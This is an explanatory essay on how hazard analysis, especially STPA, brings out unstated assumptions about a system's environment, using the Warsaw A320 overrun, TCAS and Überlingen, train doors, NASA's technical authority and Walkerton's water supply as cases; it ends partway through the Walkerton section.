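# Finding unstated assumptions about a system's environment through hazard analysis

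## What a guarantee assumes about the world, and why some of it goes unsaid

Hazard analysis is the part of safety engineering in which analysts search a design for states that could lead to a loss, and for the causes of those states, before the loss happens. Some causes are inside the design, such as a valve that sticks, and others are outside it. A footbridge that is safe when a crowd strolls across it may be unsafe when the crowd marches in step. An engineer who certifies such a bridge as safe is assuming that crowds won't march across it, whether or not she writes that down. Every guarantee of safety depends on assumptions like this about the surrounding world. If one of them is false, people can die even when every component works exactly as its designer intended.

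A system is whatever its builders design and are responsible for. Its boundary separates it from everything else, and its environment is everything outside that boundary that affects whether the system meets its goal, including people and organisations. An environment assumption is a statement about the environment that must be true for a guarantee or plan to hold. It is unstated when a design, proof or plan relies on it but does not record it.

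The boundary between a system and its environment depends on whose job is being described. In *The meaning of requirements*, the software engineer Jackson (1997) separates what the developers are to build, which he calls the machine, from what is already there. For the developers of an aircraft's electronics, he counts the pilot, the engines, the landing gear, the atmosphere and the runways as environment. For the firm that builds the whole aircraft, the landing gear is part of the product. The same statement about how the gear behaves is therefore an environment assumption for one team and a design decision for the other, and each can easily think the other has dealt with it. Another definition, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from a paper by Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave, limits the environment to the part of the real world "relevant" to the project.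 Someone has to judge in advance what is relevant, and whatever they judge irrelevant is not described.

### Assumption, specification, requirement

Zave and Jackson worked out in the 1990s how statements about the world and statements about the machine fit together. A requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the environment: when somebody presses the button, the lift comes to that floor. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do at its interface with the world, using only signals it can read and switches it can operate. There is usually a gap between the two, because customers care about things the machine cannot sense. Lift software has no direct access to the position of the car. It can read a sensor at each floor, and it can turn a motor on and off. Domain assumptions, W, close the gap. They describe how the world behaves regardless of the software,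 and in Jackson's lift one of them is that a rising car will travel another 8 inches after the motor cuts out, then halt. The scheme fits on one line:

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol in the middle means that R follows logically from W and S together. Jackson, who writes E where others write W, requires that the deduction work "with no further knowledge of the environment". This condition helps engineers find unstated assumptions, because any other premise they need to derive R is one. Zave, in her account of the joint work, even says that for requirements the environment "is the only thing".

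An example often used in software courses illustrates the scheme. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards. Using it in flight would be catastrophic, so the designers want a lock to prevent that.

- R: the pilot can engage reverse thrust when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.
- S: the software enables reverse thrust when, and only when, the wheels are turning.
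- W: the wheels turn when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway.

Replacing "the wheels are turning" in S with its equivalent from W gives R, and that step is valid. But when an aircraft lands on standing water, its tyres can ride up on a film of water and slide without turning, which pilots call aquaplaning. The aircraft is then on the runway, but its wheels are still, so reverse thrust stays locked. The software has met S, but R is false because W is false.

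The proof is still valid. A valid proof rules out only a false conclusion from true premises, and here a premise is false. Rechecking the logic or testing the software against the specification S would therefore reveal nothing wrong. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, classes both checks as verification. He classes the separate question of whether the developers discovered and understood all the relevant properties of the world as validation. More work on the proof cannot answer that question.

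### What happened at Warsaw

Teachers usually attach the example to Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993, killing two people. According to the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994), the turning of the wheels played no part in unlocking the reversers, so the textbook version gets the mechanism wrong. The aircraft had three means of braking, each with its own condition for activating.

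| Device | Condition for it to work | Seconds after the right main gear first touched |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both | Full deployment at about 11 |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears | First movement at about 12, full effect at about 14 |
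| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed on both gears above 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates | First effect at about 13 |

It took a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress one shock absorber. Earlier aircraft had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, so the crew came in about 20 knots faster than normal and banked to the right to counter a crosswind. But a weather front was passing over the airfield, and by touchdown the wind had shifted to a tailwind of about 18 knots, against a limit of 10. The right gear touched down 770 m past the runway threshold. The wings still carried so much of the aircraft's weight that the left gear did not register contact until nine seconds and about 755 m later. The crew felt the first bump and apparently thought that both gears were on the runway.

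In this scheme, S enabled the reversers when both shock absorbers were compressed, and W was the assumption that both are compressed whenever the aircraft is on the runway. A fast, gentle landing with one wing low made W false for nine seconds. The aircraft also aquaplaned, probably from the start of the rollout, which lengthened the stopping distance but did not keep the reversers locked.

W has two halves. The first is that if both shock absorbers are compressed, the aircraft is on the ground. The system relies on this half to keep the reversers from deploying in the air, and it stayed true throughout. The second half is the converse, that an aircraft on the ground has both shock absorbers compressed, and this half failed. A designer who worries mainly about deployment in flight has every reason to scrutinise the first half and may give the second much less thought. The investigators described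 the system's logic but not its designers' notes, so their account doesn't show whether anyone at Airbus wrote the second half down.

The textbook section *Reliability requirements* draws the usual lesson, that the braking software operated according to its specification. That is fair, but a false assumption does not fully explain the accident. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions as the cause, and found that they could still have abandoned the landing and gone around. It listed the braking logic second, as something that limited what the crew could do. When both landing gears had touched down, 1,275 m of runway remained, and at its average deceleration the aircraft needed about 310 m more. One cannot simply compare the 755 m lost with the 310 m missing, because earlier braking would have begun at a higher speed and with more lift on the wings.

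### Contracts that lapse

Engineers who assemble systems from parts often express the same idea as an assume-guarantee contract. The supplier of a component states an assumption A about the component's surroundings and a guarantee G about its behaviour. The component meets the contract if G holds whenever A does. In logic, this is the implication "if A, then G", which is true whenever A is false. So if A fails, the component can do anything, however dangerous, without putting its supplier in breach of the contract.

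A bare contract doesn't require the component to detect that its assumption A has failed, or to fall back on something safer. Someone has to write a further contract for that case. The A320 had no such fallback for its spoilers and reversers. The crew could not override the lock, and the Polish investigators recommended that Airbus look into providing an override for emergencies.

Contracts let engineers check a large system piece by piece, because the guarantee of one component can serve as the assumption of the next. The assumptions left at the edge of the system, which no component guarantees, are the environment assumptions of the whole. The A320 shows how one can be missed. A landing gear supplier can guarantee that a shock absorber compresses under 6,300 kg. But whether each leg bears that load at touchdown depends on speed, wind and bank angle, and therefore on pilots and weather,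 which no supplier can guarantee.

### Why some assumptions stay off the page

Military planners have terms for stated and unstated assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a five-step procedure that RAND, an American research institute, developed for the US Army. It defines an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. The definition does not depend on whether the assertion is true, because people will argue vehemently that their own assumptions are facts.

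Dewar and colleagues divide explicit assumptions into directed and elected ones, and implicit assumptions into unrecognised and suppressed ones. A directed assumption comes from above, as when headquarters tells the planners to assume that NATO will still exist in 15 years. Planners choose elected assumptions themselves, for instance that no major nuclear exchange will occur in the period. Dewar and colleagues found both kinds of implicit assumption in an Army concept for future warfare. The planners who wrote it had not recognised that they were assuming at least parity with any enemy in long-range weapons, and they had suppressed the assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years.

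The most obvious reason an assumption goes unrecognised is familiarity. Dewar and colleagues write of judgments that have "ossified into 'facts'" in an organisation's thinking, and give the example of a diner who takes it for granted that the top of the salt shaker is screwed on. *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) reviews psychological findings on biases that distort judgments of risk, two of which also help explain why assumptions are missed. People who cannot think how an event might come about tend to treat it as impossible, and people who have found one possible cause tend to stop looking for others.

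Assumptions can also go unstated over time as people inherit designs and plans. A design or plan that worked in one place carries its assumptions along when somebody moves it to another. Easterbrook imagines a door system that relies on passwords. It may work well in an office, where staff remember their passwords and keep them private, but fail entirely in a home for the elderly, where residents share theirs because they can't remember them. The software is the same in both places. The office workers' habits were part of W all along, but nobody in the office had a reason to mention them. Organisations also inherit assumptions from their own earlier plans. Dewar and colleagues prefer to start from a written plan because current operations are often a mixture of earlier plans and improvised adjustments, whose assumptions are harder to recover.

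Two organisations can also make different assumptions about the same system, and the Warsaw investigation seems to contain an example. Lufthansa's manual let crews add as much as 20 knots in wind shear if the runway was long enough. It warned that excess speed could lengthen the rollout by about a quarter, but gave no method for calculating the landing distance at that speed. Airbus's manual allowed 15 knots, and in its comments on the accident the company warned against holding the extra speed until touchdown. Airbus and Lufthansa seem to have assumed different touchdown speeds for the A320, and the stopping distance depended on which was right.

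Suppressed assumptions go unstated because they are politically uncomfortable. The officers who drafted Army doctrine presumably knew that a government can merge or abolish an army, but a doctrine paper was not the place to discuss it. Dewar and colleagues take no position on whether such assumptions should stay suppressed, but they recommend reviewing them from time to time, in private if necessary. The distinction between suppressed and unrecognised assumptions is not always clear. Leveson describes "defensive avoidance", the tendency to rationalise away a topic that is stressful or that conflicts with other pressing goals. A manager who does this is partly aware of what he is leaving out.

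The distinction still matters for choosing a method. Someone has to ask a question that nobody in the room had thought of to bring out an unrecognised assumption. When an assumption is suppressed, somebody in the room already knows the answer but may not be able to give it without repercussions.

### Finding, judging and noticing

Writing down an assumption is the first of three jobs, and being good at one doesn't guarantee being good at the others. The second is to judge whether the assumption matters. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan or design (Dewar and colleagues use the word "important"). It is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period considered. An assumption can be load-bearing without being vulnerable. Every aircraft design depends on the law of gravity, for example, but no plausible event could break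 that law. In the Army study, the planners assumed that the Army would fight alongside other nations' forces. This assumption was not load-bearing, although it sounds weighty, because operations would go on much as before if it proved false in some war. The assumption that the long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, since the concept would be in serious trouble without them.

That study identified 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the published examples, the planners thought in retrospect that only the implicit ones were arguably important. This is weak evidence, because it is their own judgment of a single document, but it gives a reason to doubt that an organisation's published list of assumptions contains the ones its plans depend on.

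The remaining task is to watch for failed assumptions for as long as the system runs. An assumption that was true at the design review may become false later, and the system itself may cause the change. Jackson points out that W has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is operating, and that traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict under those conditions. He also grants that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Catching a failed assumption requires a signal and somebody who responds to it. At Warsaw the cockpit display showed the tailwind and the pilots discussed the change in the wind, but they continued the landing.

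The 1984 release of poison gas from Union Carbide's pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, is a grimmer case, because the assumptions were written down. The operating manual required staff to keep the chemical cold and never fill the tanks more than halfway. As Leveson recounts, the plant was losing money, and someone turned off the refrigeration unit. The staff then raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed the one early warning that the tank was heating up. An audit two years earlier had listed most of the practices that led directly to the release, but Union Carbide never checked whether anyone had corrected them.

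## STPA: finding assumptions by examining control loops

The operating manual at Bhopal stated the key assumptions, but people stopped keeping to them. When nobody has written an assumption down, analysts have to find it first. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed for systems that combine machinery, software and people. Analysts identify who or what controls each dangerous process and what each controller has to know to control it safely. Much of that knowledge is about the environment, so analysts tend to find unstated assumptions as they identify it.

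### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Many older hazard analyses look for component failures, meaning parts that stop doing what their specifications require. But a system can go wrong while every part works. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in their handbook on STPA. A car rental company in Washington state had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the devices. The ferry system stood still until enough tow trucks arrived to remove the disabled cars. The device's designers had apparently assumed that a car moving with its engine off was being stolen. A search for component failures would not have found that assumption, because no part failed.

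Leveson's model of how accidents happen, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), covers such cases by treating safety as a control problem. Engineers state constraints that must hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft in flight, and a loss happens when the controls do not enforce them. Control can break down because a component fails, but also because software follows a bad rule, two controllers give conflicting orders, or a manager never hears about a leak.

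STAMP is so broad that almost any accident can be described afterwards as inadequate control, so its ability to explain past accidents is weak evidence for it. Its value depends on whether it helps analysts find causes they would otherwise have missed, which only trials against other methods can show.

The basic unit of the model is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a computer or an organisation, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, which represents the state and behaviour of the process. A person's process model is a set of beliefs, and a computer's is a set of stored values, such as "landed: yes". The controller uses its process model to choose commands, so one false entry can lead it to issue a disastrous command even when it follows a sensible rule.

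In Leveson and Thomas's account of the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, sensors in the spacecraft's legs were there to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines at once, but they also gave a false signal when the legs unfolded. The software recorded a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers expected the false signal, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. Leveson and Thomas suggest that it was left out because the software was not meant to be running when the legs unfolded, and that the programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. If so, the requirements relied on an assumption about when the software would run, and the programmers broke it without knowing that it existed.

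### The four steps

Each step of STPA takes the output of the one before, although analysts go back and revise as they learn more.

| Step | Starting point | Output | Assumptions that tend to come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the purpose | What the people concerned cannot accept losing, and the system boundary | Losses, hazards, constraints on the whole system | Favourable conditions outside the system |
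| 2. Model the control structure | The constraints, and whatever design exists | A diagram of controllers, commands and feedback, with each controller's responsibilities | Each controller does its job, and feedback matches the facts |
| 3. Identify unsafe control actions | Every command in the diagram | Commands that lead to a hazard in a stated context, and constraints on each controller | Safeguards will catch a bad command |
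| 4. Identify loss scenarios | The unsafe control actions and the loops around them | Causes, which designers turn into requirements, tests and procedures | Feedback arrives and commands take effect |

The first step depends on defining a hazard exactly, as a system state that, together with worst-case environment conditions, will lead to a loss. In Leveson and Thomas's example, radioactive material that escapes from a nuclear power plant may harm nobody if the wind carries it away from the nearest city. But the plant's engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say in where the city is, so the hazard is the release itself. Suppose an engineer wants to leave small releases off the list of hazards because the wind usually blows out to sea. Under this definition, she can't count on that, so she has to acknowledge that she was assuming a favourable wind.

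The analysts choose which losses to list, however, and every later step depends on that choice. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) applies the method to a pump that lets hospital patients give themselves painkillers. If the only listed loss is death or injury, the analysts will look for ways the pump could deliver an overdose. Too small a dose becomes a hazard only when Thomas adds a second loss, that the patient's pain is not relieved. If untreated pain were not listed as a loss, no later step would lead the analysts to an assumption about how soon a nurse refills the pump, for example.

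In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, with commands as arrows pointing down and feedback as arrows pointing up. Leveson and Thomas use the automatic wheel brakes of an airliner as their main example. They make the brake computer responsible for braking after landing, so its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed. The computer needs feedback to determine this, and they suggest switches that detect weight on the wheels. Using the switches this way assumes that there is weight on the wheels when, and only when, the aircraft has landed, which is the kind of assumption that failed at Warsaw. The analysts can find similar assumptions by asking, for each feedback arrow, what fact the controller infers from the signal and when that inference could be wrong.

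Responsibilities also contain assumptions. In the braking example, the crew has to monitor the automatic brakes and take over by hand if they malfunction. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing control with obedience. An arrow from air traffic control to the cockpit means only that a channel exists, and the analysts still have to consider what happens if an instruction is wrong, late or ignored. The diagram also usually omits purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. Analysts who rely on it alone could therefore miss an assumption that two backup cables will never burn together.

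In the third step, the analysts take each command and ask how it could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas list four ways:

- the controller does not give the command when it should;
- the controller gives the command when it should not;
- the command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Every entry has to state a context, because designers would never include a command that was always unsafe. One valid entry is "The automatic brakes engage during a normal takeoff." The analysts then invert it to get the constraint that the brakes must not engage during a normal takeoff.

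The analysts also record unsafe commands that an existing safeguard ought to catch. For example, if the automatic brakes fail to engage on landing, an engineer may object that this is harmless because the crew can brake by hand. Leveson and Thomas keep the entry anyway, since the safeguard may not work or may be too weak. The objection is worth recording too, because the engineer is assuming that the crew will notice in time and that braking by hand will be enough.

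In the fourth step, the analysts look for the causes of each unsafe command. A controller may break down, follow a bad rule, receive an unsafe instruction from another controller, or have a false process model. The process model may be false because feedback is wrong, late or missing, or because the controller misreads it. In the braking example, the wheel speed can briefly read zero while the anti-skid system is working, and the brake computer may then register that the aircraft has stopped. The analysts also consider safe commands that never take effect, for example because a valve sticks.

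One of the handbook's scenarios is close to the Warsaw accident. In it, the brake computer registers that the aircraft is still in the air because the wheels are aquaplaning on a wet runway, or because a crosswind landing has produced conflicting signals. This shows that STPA can include such causes, but not that analysts would have found them before 1993. The handbook appeared 25 years after the accident, and its introduction describes a similar overrun on a wet runway.

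### A collision-avoidance system

TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System) is a device that most commercial aircraft must carry. It is meant to prevent mid-air collisions when air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have both failed to keep aircraft apart. It uses signals from other aircraft's transponders, radio devices that report information such as altitude, to calculate which aircraft are on course to come too close. A traffic advisory shows the pilot where another aircraft is. A resolution advisory gives a vertical maneuver for avoiding it, such as descending or climbing faster. TCAS never instructs the pilot to turn.

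Leveson takes the assumptions behind TCAS partly from a hazard analysis and partly from a specification she had written for it, which records design decisions together with the reasons for them. One requirement is that TCAS must protect any two aircraft closing at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. The figures are based on the assumption that a commercial aircraft flies at up to 600 knots and climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so two of them meeting head-on, one climbing and one descending, close at up to twice those rates. If airlines introduced a faster aircraft, TCAS would still work as designed, but the requirement would no longer cover every encounter.

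TCAS must also cope with up to 24 aircraft within 5 nautical miles. The specification assumes that traffic might become that dense by 1990 and would not become denser over the next 20 years. That period had ended by the time Leveson published her paper in 2015. Many TCAS calculations depend on the assumed density, and she recommends monitoring the actual density so that engineers know when to redo them.

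The specification also lists seven assumptions about the environment, EA1 to EA7.

| | Assumption | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| EA1 | Aircraft can communicate with one another reliably | Equipment on all the aircraft involved |
| EA2 | The aircraft carrying TCAS has a Mode S transponder, the type TCAS needs | The aircraft's own equipment |
| EA3 | All aircraft have working transponders | Each country's airspace rules, and compliance with them |
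| EA4 | All aircraft have legal identification numbers | National aviation authorities and international agreement |
| EA5 | Other aircraft report their altitude to within 100 feet | Other aircraft's equipment |
| EA6 | The aircraft's own altitude-measuring system meets an industry standard | The aircraft's own equipment |
| EA7 | A threatening aircraft will not manoeuvre abruptly in a way that defeats the escape | Other pilots and air traffic controllers |

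An airline that buys TCAS can check EA2 and EA6 on its own aircraft. The other five assumptions depend at least partly on people and equipment outside the airline's control. If EA3 does not hold, TCAS neither displays the aircraft without a working transponder nor advises the pilot how to avoid it. Leveson points out that unmanned aircraft could violate EA7, because her specification assumed that aircraft would have human pilots.

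The hazard analysis shows how one assumption can lead to another. Leveson lists six hazards. H1 is that TCAS causes or contributes to a near midair collision, and H3 is that it causes or contributes to the pilot losing control of the aircraft. The chain that begins with H3 has four more links:

1. From H3 comes a constraint, SC.6: TCAS must not disrupt pilots or air traffic control during critical phases of flight, or disrupt the operation of the aircraft.
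2. The analysts find a scenario that breaks SC.6, in which a resolution advisory distracts a pilot who is on the ground or in the middle of taking off.
3. The designers add a safeguard, SC6.1, which lets the pilot switch to a mode that displays traffic advisories but no resolution advisories.
4. The safeguard depends on a new assumption: pilots will use this mode only during takeoff, or on final approach to parallel runways, where aircraft come close to each other as a matter of routine.

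A pilot who forgets to switch back will receive no escape instructions for the rest of the flight, so the safeguard against H3 has created a new way for H1 to occur. Procedures and training can make forgetting less likely, but only if pilots follow them. Leveson does not claim that analysts can end this chain of assumptions by analysis alone. She recommends checking how pilots actually use the mode, so that misuse can serve as a leading indicator, a warning sign that an assumption is failing.

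Other features of TCAS have similar limits. TCAS stops working for up to 20 seconds if a pilot runs its self-test in flight, so its designers assume that pilots will rarely do so. It also won't issue an advisory for a conflict that began before the pilot turned it on, so they assume that pilots normally turn it on before takeoff.

*Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* (Leveson, 2004) describes how a starting value can hide an assumption. TCAS gives no resolution advisories within 500 feet of the ground, to avoid interfering with landings, and its logic assumes that the crew powers it up on the ground. If a pilot restarts it in flight and its altitude entry starts at zero, it will give no resolution advisories until it gets an altimeter reading, although the pilot may think it is fully working. Leveson recommends starting every entry in the process model at "unknown", so that the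 software has to handle missing information explicitly.

### What had failed before Überlingen

In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany, while a Swiss air traffic control centre was handling both. According to Leveson, three things influenced how a pilot responded to a threatened collision: TCAS, the air traffic controller, and the airline, through its procedures and training. The designers of TCAS knew that its advice might contradict the controller's. At that time there was no practical way to send its advisories to the ground automatically, so a controller could not see them. The designers therefore decided that the pilot should follow TCAS immediately and the co-pilot should tell the controller by radio.

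This arrangement relied on at least three assumptions about people, and all three were false on the night of the collision.

- **Two controllers would be on duty.** At night, the Swiss centre had not been keeping to this for some time.
- **Pilots would follow TCAS if a controller told them something different.** Nobody had checked whether they did, so it is unknown whether crews had broken the rule before.
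- **The airline was training its pilots to follow TCAS.** The airline involved had not done so for a long time. Apparently either nobody had the job of making sure, or whoever had it was not doing it.

Maintenance work on the centre's equipment that night had also disabled the alarm that would have warned the controller of the conflict. He didn't know it was off, and Leveson thinks he could have adjusted his behaviour if he had.

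Leveson's 2004 analysis of TCAS suggests how much of this STPA can find. She notes from the control structure alone that TCAS and the controller can both instruct the pilot, and that the controller cannot see what TCAS has advised. She adds that a rule requiring pilots to follow TCAS creates a new unsafe action to examine, because a pilot may break the rule. This reasoning applies directly to Überlingen, but it is not a prediction, because she published it two years after the collision.

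The 2004 analysis also left out management, to allow a fair comparison with an official study of TCAS that had done the same. Managers decide staffing and training, so two of the three assumptions were outside its scope, although Leveson notes that analysts could include them. But better analysis would not necessarily have prevented the collision. The arrangement's designers already expected two controllers to be on duty and crews to have the right training, but nobody was checking that this was still the case.

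### Listing every context

In the third step, the analysts must think of contexts in which a command would be dangerous, and they can easily overlook one. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, describes earlier uses of STPA as ad hoc and sets out a formal procedure. He makes a similar complaint about fault trees, diagrams that trace an undesirable event back to combinations of failures. An analyst building one cannot check whether it includes all the causes. His example, part of a fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, omits the possibility that the controller does not notice a conflict alert on the screen. In *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*, Thomas lists checks for completeness and consistency among the reasons for formalising STPA.

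His procedure breaks each potentially hazardous action into four parts: the controller, the command, whether the controller gives or withholds it, and the context. A context is a combination of values, one for each relevant variable in the process model. Timing becomes part of the context too. For instance, if a robotic arm must not capture a spacecraft "too early" because the spacecraft's thrusters may still be firing, the analyst can list "thrusters on" as a value. This helps the programmer more than "too early" does, because the programmer can write a rule that refers to it.

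Thomas illustrates the procedure with a computer that opens and closes the doors of a train. The three hazards are that the doors close on a person in the doorway, that they open while the train is moving or away from a station, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. In a small version of the example, the process model has three variables with two values each, which gives eight contexts. The computer can give or withhold the command to open the doors in each context, so the analysts must judge 16 cases.

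| Train | Position | Emergency | Computer gives "open" | Computer withholds "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | At a platform | No | Safe | Safe |
| Stopped | At a platform | Yes | Safe | Hazard |
| Stopped | Elsewhere | No | Hazard | Safe |
| Stopped | Elsewhere | Yes | Hazard | Hazard |
| Moving | At a platform | No | Hazard | Safe |
| Moving | At a platform | Yes | Hazard | Hazard |
| Moving | Elsewhere | No | Hazard | Safe |
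| Moving | Elsewhere | Yes | Hazard | Hazard |

Ten of the 16 cases are hazardous. In three contexts the computer creates a hazard whatever it does. In one of these, the train has stopped between stations during an emergency, perhaps in a tunnel with a fire on board. If the doors stay shut, people are trapped, and if they open, people climb down onto the track. A designer who decides that the doors should open is assuming that the track is safe to walk on, with no other train coming and any live rail switched off. Somebody outside the train has to ensure this. An analyst who thought only about ordinary journeys might miss this assumption, but she has to consider the case when she works through the table.

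Such a table includes every combination of the listed values of the listed variables, for each listed command of each listed controller, both given and withheld. This completeness is relative to the vocabulary that the analysts chose. They may still have chosen the wrong variables, divided them into the wrong values, missed hazards or misjudged cases. The table also doesn't contain the causes that they look for in the fourth step.

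The same limit applies to Leveson and Thomas's claim that their four types of unsafe control action are "provably complete". The claim is logically plausible, since in any given context a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command it gives can be wrong in itself, in its timing or in its duration. But a complete list of types doesn't ensure that the analysts have thought of every context.

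The tables also grow quickly. Each two-valued variable doubles the number of contexts, so ten of them produce 1,024 contexts and 2,048 cases for a single command. Thomas introduces ways to automate part of the work. Analysts can also merge rows when a variable makes no difference. For example, opening the doors is a hazard in all four contexts where the train is moving, so one rule can cover them.

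### A variable that nobody listed

If a variable is missing from the process model, the table has no row for dangers that depend on it. The three variables in the train example don't include whether anyone is standing in the doorway. If the analysts used the same eight contexts for the command to close the doors, no row would describe the doors closing on a person. They would have a good chance of noticing this, because that is one of the three hazards and no row would lead to it, and they could then add the variable.

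The analysts get no such warning when the hazards also omit the missing variable. Suppose a train has stopped with the platform on its left, there is no emergency, and the computer opens the doors on the right. The command is safe according to the first row of the table, but passengers could step out onto the track. The analysts need a variable for the side the platform is on, and separate commands for the left and right doors. They have to learn this from a source other than the table, such as a driver, an accident report or a visit to a station.

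The analysts' list can also include a variable that is missing from the controller's process model. A controller can avoid a hazardous context only if its process model contains every variable that defines that context. Analysts can compare their list with the process model, and each missing variable indicates either missing feedback or an assumption that the variable will keep a safe value. In the TCAS example, the air traffic controller's process model lacks the advice that TCAS has given the crew. An analyst who lists this variable gets a row in which the controller tells a crew to descend while TCAS is telling it to climb. She will also find that the controller has no automatic way of knowing about the conflict, so he has to rely on the co-pilot's radio call.

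The other failures at Überlingen are harder to find this way. An analyst could find the silent alarm in the fourth step, as feedback that does not arrive. But when she lists what a controller needs to know to keep two aircraft apart, she has little reason to include the number of controllers on duty, because it is not a fact about the aircraft. She is more likely to find it if her diagram also includes the managers who decide how many people work at night.

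## Putting organisations and regulators into the hazard analysis

Analysts include the managers who arrange a control room's night staffing by treating them as controllers, like a pilot or a brake computer. Such a manager is responsible for keeping enough trained people on duty. Her commands are rosters and training orders, and her feedback comes from attendance records, complaints and audits. Her process model is what she believes about the control room at night. If staff have begun to work alone and nobody has told her, her process model is wrong and she has no reason to change the roster.

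Regulators and suppliers fit into the diagram in the same way. A regulator issues standards and licences, and learns from inspections and incident reports whether companies comply. A company directs its suppliers through contracts, and learns what they did from test results or site visits. Leveson's control structure for the Macondo oil well, which blew out in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, includes a government agency and the people responsible for sealing the well with cement. BP's local manager believed that the cement had sealed the well and ordered the removal of the drilling mud, whose weight held back the oil and gas. The rig had few sensors that could have shown him he was wrong, so his decision depended on an assumption about other people's work.

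Adding an organisation to the diagram can turn an assumption about the environment into a design decision, just as landing gear is part of the environment for one team and part of the product for another. For a local health officer, "the laboratory will tell me if the water is unsafe" is an assumption about the environment, but a government designing the whole water system has to make telling the officer somebody's duty. Leveson does not prescribe who should have each duty, as long as somebody enforces each constraint. That could be a regulator, a parent company or a contractor.

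### One responsibility at NASA

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA added an Independent Technical Authority (ITA) to the management of its crewed spaceflight programme to keep technical decisions about safety independent of cost and schedule. Leveson begins her analysis of the ITA with a hazard much broader than any in the TCAS example: poor engineering and management decisions that lead to the loss of a shuttle or serious injury to its crew. From this hazard she derives requirements for the organisation, including that NASA must establish, enforce and maintain state-of-the-art safety standards.

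The analysts then check that somebody is responsible for each requirement. One duty of NASA's Chief Engineer is to develop, monitor and maintain the standards. Leveson lists four ways the Chief Engineer could fail in this duty. She says each violates an assumption behind the design of the control structure, but does not write the assumptions out. One can reconstruct each one by asking what would have to be true for the failure not to happen.

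| Unsafe control action | Assumption it violates (reconstructed) |
|---|---|
| The Chief Engineer creates no general technical and safety standards | Projects have standards to follow |
| The Chief Engineer creates inadequate standards | The Chief Engineer knows enough about the hazards and current engineering practice to write adequate ones |
| The standards weaken under outside pressure, because the process for approving changes is flawed | The approval process can withstand pressure over money and deadlines |
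| The standards stay the same while the environment and NASA's needs change | Somebody notices changes that matter, and the Chief Engineer acts on them |

The ITA depends on the assumption that its approval process can withstand pressure, because it has little purpose if budget concerns can override its decisions. That assumption could plausibly fail. Leveson points out that the financial and political pressures that led to the loss of Columbia still existed when the shuttles flew again.

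A safeguard against one of the failures in the last two rows can also make the other more likely. If NASA makes its standards hard to change, outside pressure is less likely to weaken them, but the Chief Engineer will find it harder to update them when conditions change. An analyst who considered only one of these failures might miss this conflict when recommending a safeguard.

The Chief Engineer cannot do everything alone, so NASA delegated some duties. An official called the System Technical Warrant Holder decides on waivers, which are permissions to depart from a technical requirement. Leveson lists three things that could go wrong:

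- the warrant holder approves an unsafe waiver;
- the warrant holder approves designs without checking that they meet the safety requirements, and waivers become routine;
- reviews take so long that engineers start to work around the warrant holder.

In the last case, the warrant holder may judge every request correctly and still fail to keep the shuttle safe. The structure depends on the assumption that engineers with a deadline will wait for an answer. Leveson suggests measuring how long reviews take, so that NASA can investigate if they start to take longer. She says all three problems contributed to the loss of Columbia, although nobody had identified them as risks at the time.

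### Who reports a bad water test

In her 2004 report, Leveson applies STPA to the public water supply in Ontario, Canada, and compares the result with an accident in Walkerton, a town of about 4,600 people. In May 2000, heavy rain carried bacteria from farm manure into one of the town's wells. About 2,300 people fell ill and seven died.

The hazard is that the public is exposed to harmful contaminants through drinking water. Leveson derives two constraints from it. Water quality must not fall far enough to harm public health, and if it does, the authorities must reduce people's exposure, such as by telling them to boil their water. The provincial government is at the top of her diagram and controls its ministries through laws, budgets and appointments. The Ministry of the Environment oversees the local water utilities. The Ministry of Health works through local health departments, where a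 Medical Officer of Health can issue a boil-water advisory.

Leveson works out where the laboratories belong by asking what each controller needs to know:

1. A utility's operators have to check that the chlorine is working, so somebody must test samples of the water.
2. Only large towns can afford a laboratory of their own, so the diagram needs separate laboratories.
3. The Ministry of the Environment has to oversee water quality, so it needs the results as well.
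4. The laboratory can send the results to the utility, which passes them on, or it can send them to both. If it sends them to both, the utility cannot misreport them to the ministry, by accident or on purpose.

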